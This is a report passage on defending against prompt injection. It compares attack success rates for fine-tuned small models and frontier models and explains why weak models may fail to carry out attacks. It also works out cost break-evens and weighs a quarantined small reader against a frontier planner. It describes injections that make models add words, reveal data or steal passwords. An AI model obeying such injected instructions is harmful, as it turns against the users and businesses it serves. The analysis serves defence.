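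These attacks were static, and an attack counted as successful only if the model printed a single word and nothing else. Suri and McCrae (2025) later used HouYi, a tool that recombines and mutates injections over several generations, in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They trained three small models to summarise beauty-product reviews, and counted an attack as successful if the model added an unwanted word to its summary or revealed the date.

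| Model | Overlap with reference summary (maximum 1) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Jatmo | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Jatmo | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, Jatmo | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

Jatmo still helped a great deal, but it no longer seemed nearly immune. Suri and McCrae think that base models learn to follow instructions to some extent from the tutorials and programming advice in their pretraining text. Code-related words and commands in other languages were especially effective. The models that summarised better were also easier to hijack, although three small models are too few to establish a general trade-off. The more lenient definition of success probably explains part of the difference from the original results, since models are more likely to follow an injected instruction when they can also finish their task.

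The attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 100%, even though it had the same task-specific training as the other models. Piet and colleagues had predicted that fine-tuning would not protect a model that had already learned to follow instructions, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had. NVIDIA's recipe recommends choosing small models partly for how well they follow instructions, so the specialised models it produces may also gain little protection from their narrow training.

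Even where Jatmo works, it is a poor argument against separate channels because it uses them. The developer's instruction enters through training, and the untrusted text enters through the prompt. Piet and colleagues modelled this design on the parameterised query.

### Weak models that fail to carry out an attack

A small model may obey an injection and then make a mess of it. If it obeys with probability *o* and then carries out the command correctly with probability *e*, the attack success rate is

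p = o × e

A small model that obeys half of all injections but can carry out only 5% of those would have a lower attack success rate (2.5%) than a capable model that obeys 3% and carries out nearly all of them. This may partly explain why larger models sometimes do worse. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* warns that small models often failed on long web pages before producing anything usable, and that these failures look like resistance in the results.

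A business should not count on a small model being too weak to carry out an attack. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of *INFUSE* tasks with no attack present, yet 29.9% of attacks on it succeeded. An attack can be easier than the user's task, since stealing a password may take one command while the task takes dozens. *e* will also rise as small models become more capable.

Developers could instead make small models more robust, for example by training them to copy a robust model's responses to injections. NVIDIA's paper recommends this kind of training, called distillation, for passing on a large model's skill at a task. It is less clear whether distillation would also pass on resistance to unfamiliar attacks, given Luna's uneven results.

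A cheaper measure is to warn the model in its prompt. In 2024, Hines and colleagues had found a warning almost useless. Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands did better on a subset of *INFUSE* chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to it. They cut the average attack success rate on five inexpensive models from 58.2% to 14.3%, and to 1.4% on Qwen3 4B, but also lowered Gemma 3 12B's task completion score by 16.9 percentage points. Fisher found warnings much less effective. A one-line warning made no useful difference to open models, and about half of the attacks still worked when the prompt included a detailed policy.

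### When a frontier model pays for itself

Let *T* be the number of tokens a business processes, in millions, and *d* the extra price of the frontier model per million. Let *A* be the number of injection attempts, p(s) and p(f) the attack success rates of the small and frontier models, and *L* the average loss from a successful attack. The frontier model pays for itself when

T × d < A × (p(s) − p(f)) × L

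Suppose that the business processes 1 billion tokens, the frontier model costs $4 more per million, and there are 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that switching reduces the success rate from 2% to 0.1%. The switch costs $4,000 and prevents 19 successful attacks, so it pays if the average loss is above

$4,000 / 19 ≈ $210

Under these assumed figures, the risk of a stolen payment of $500 would justify using the frontier model, but the risk of a misleading line in a summary would not.

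If attacks make up a constant share of the text, doubling the total volume doubles both sides of the comparison and leaves the break-even point unchanged. The assumed rate is one attempt per million tokens, or one email in 2,000 if the average email has 500 tokens. The table shows how the break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

| Change | Loss per success at which the frontier model pays |
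|---|---|
| None | $210 |
| 10 attempts instead of 1,000 | $21,000 |
| Success rates of 1.3% and 0.5%, as for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the competition | $500 |
| Price difference of $0.40 instead of $4 | $21 |
| Frontier model reads only the tenth of the text that strangers could have written | $21 |
| Success rates of GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5 on *INFUSE* | Never |

Falling prices favour the frontier model even if it always costs several times as much as the small one, because the choice depends on the price difference in dollars. If both prices fall by 90%, so does the break-even loss. But cheaper tokens may lead businesses to process far more text, most of it harmless, which would reduce the number of attacks per million tokens and raise the break-even loss again.

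Average loss is also a poor guide for a company that one successful attack could bankrupt. Attackers will prefer targets where they succeed more often, so a business that saves money with a weak model may face more attempts, especially if the model's weights are public and an attacker can practise on a copy.

### A cheap reader without tools

The business could also keep the small model as a quarantined reader and have a frontier model plan the actions, as in Willison's two-model pattern.

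To compare the three options, suppose that the small model costs $1 per million tokens and the frontier model $5. Suppose that quarantine multiplies the small model's tokens by 2.8, about the median overhead reported for CaMeL, and that the planner uses $250 worth of tokens. Finally, suppose that one attempt in 1,000 still succeeds by supplying false data, which gives the quarantined system the same success rate as the frontier model. For 1 billion tokens and 1,000 attempts, the totals, including losses from attacks, are:

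| Loss per success | Small model alone | Frontier model alone | Quarantined small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2,000 | $5,050 | $3,100 |
| $150 | $4,000 | $5,150 | $3,200 |
| $1,000 | $21,000 | $6,000 | $4,050 |
| $10,000 | $201,000 | $15,000 | $13,050 |

On these assumptions, quarantine becomes the cheapest option once the average loss exceeds about $108. It costs $1,950 less than the frontier model at every level of loss. The extra tokens hardly matter as long as quarantine multiplies token use by much less than the ratio between the two prices, which is five in this example and would be 10 to 30 on NVIDIA's figures.

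But the table leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system, and of the tasks it fails to complete. If setting up the separation costs $50,000, it takes about 26 billion tokens to recover that at a saving of $1,950 per billion. Suppose that a billion tokens cover 100,000 tasks, and that each additional failure costs $1 in staff time. If quarantine makes an extra 2% of the tasks fail, the failures cost $2,000, which is more than the saving. CaMeL lowered the completion rate of the two strongest models in one test by 13.4 percentage points. A drop that large would cost $13,400, making the frontier model alone much cheaper. Even if quarantine stopped every attack, it would save money only if those attacks would have cost more than about $11,450 per billion tokens.

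For an agent with varied work, a robust model can easily be the better buy, unless the possible losses are large. For narrow, high-volume reading, a small model kept separate is the better buy. A small model that sorts emails into three categories needs no elaborate planning, and ordinary code can reject any output that is not one of the three labels. This separation costs almost nothing and loses almost no useful work, so paying five times as much per token for a more robust reader would make sense only if a wrong label were expensive. The same business could still use the frontier model for the few documents that contain instructions an agent has to follow, such as a software setup guide.
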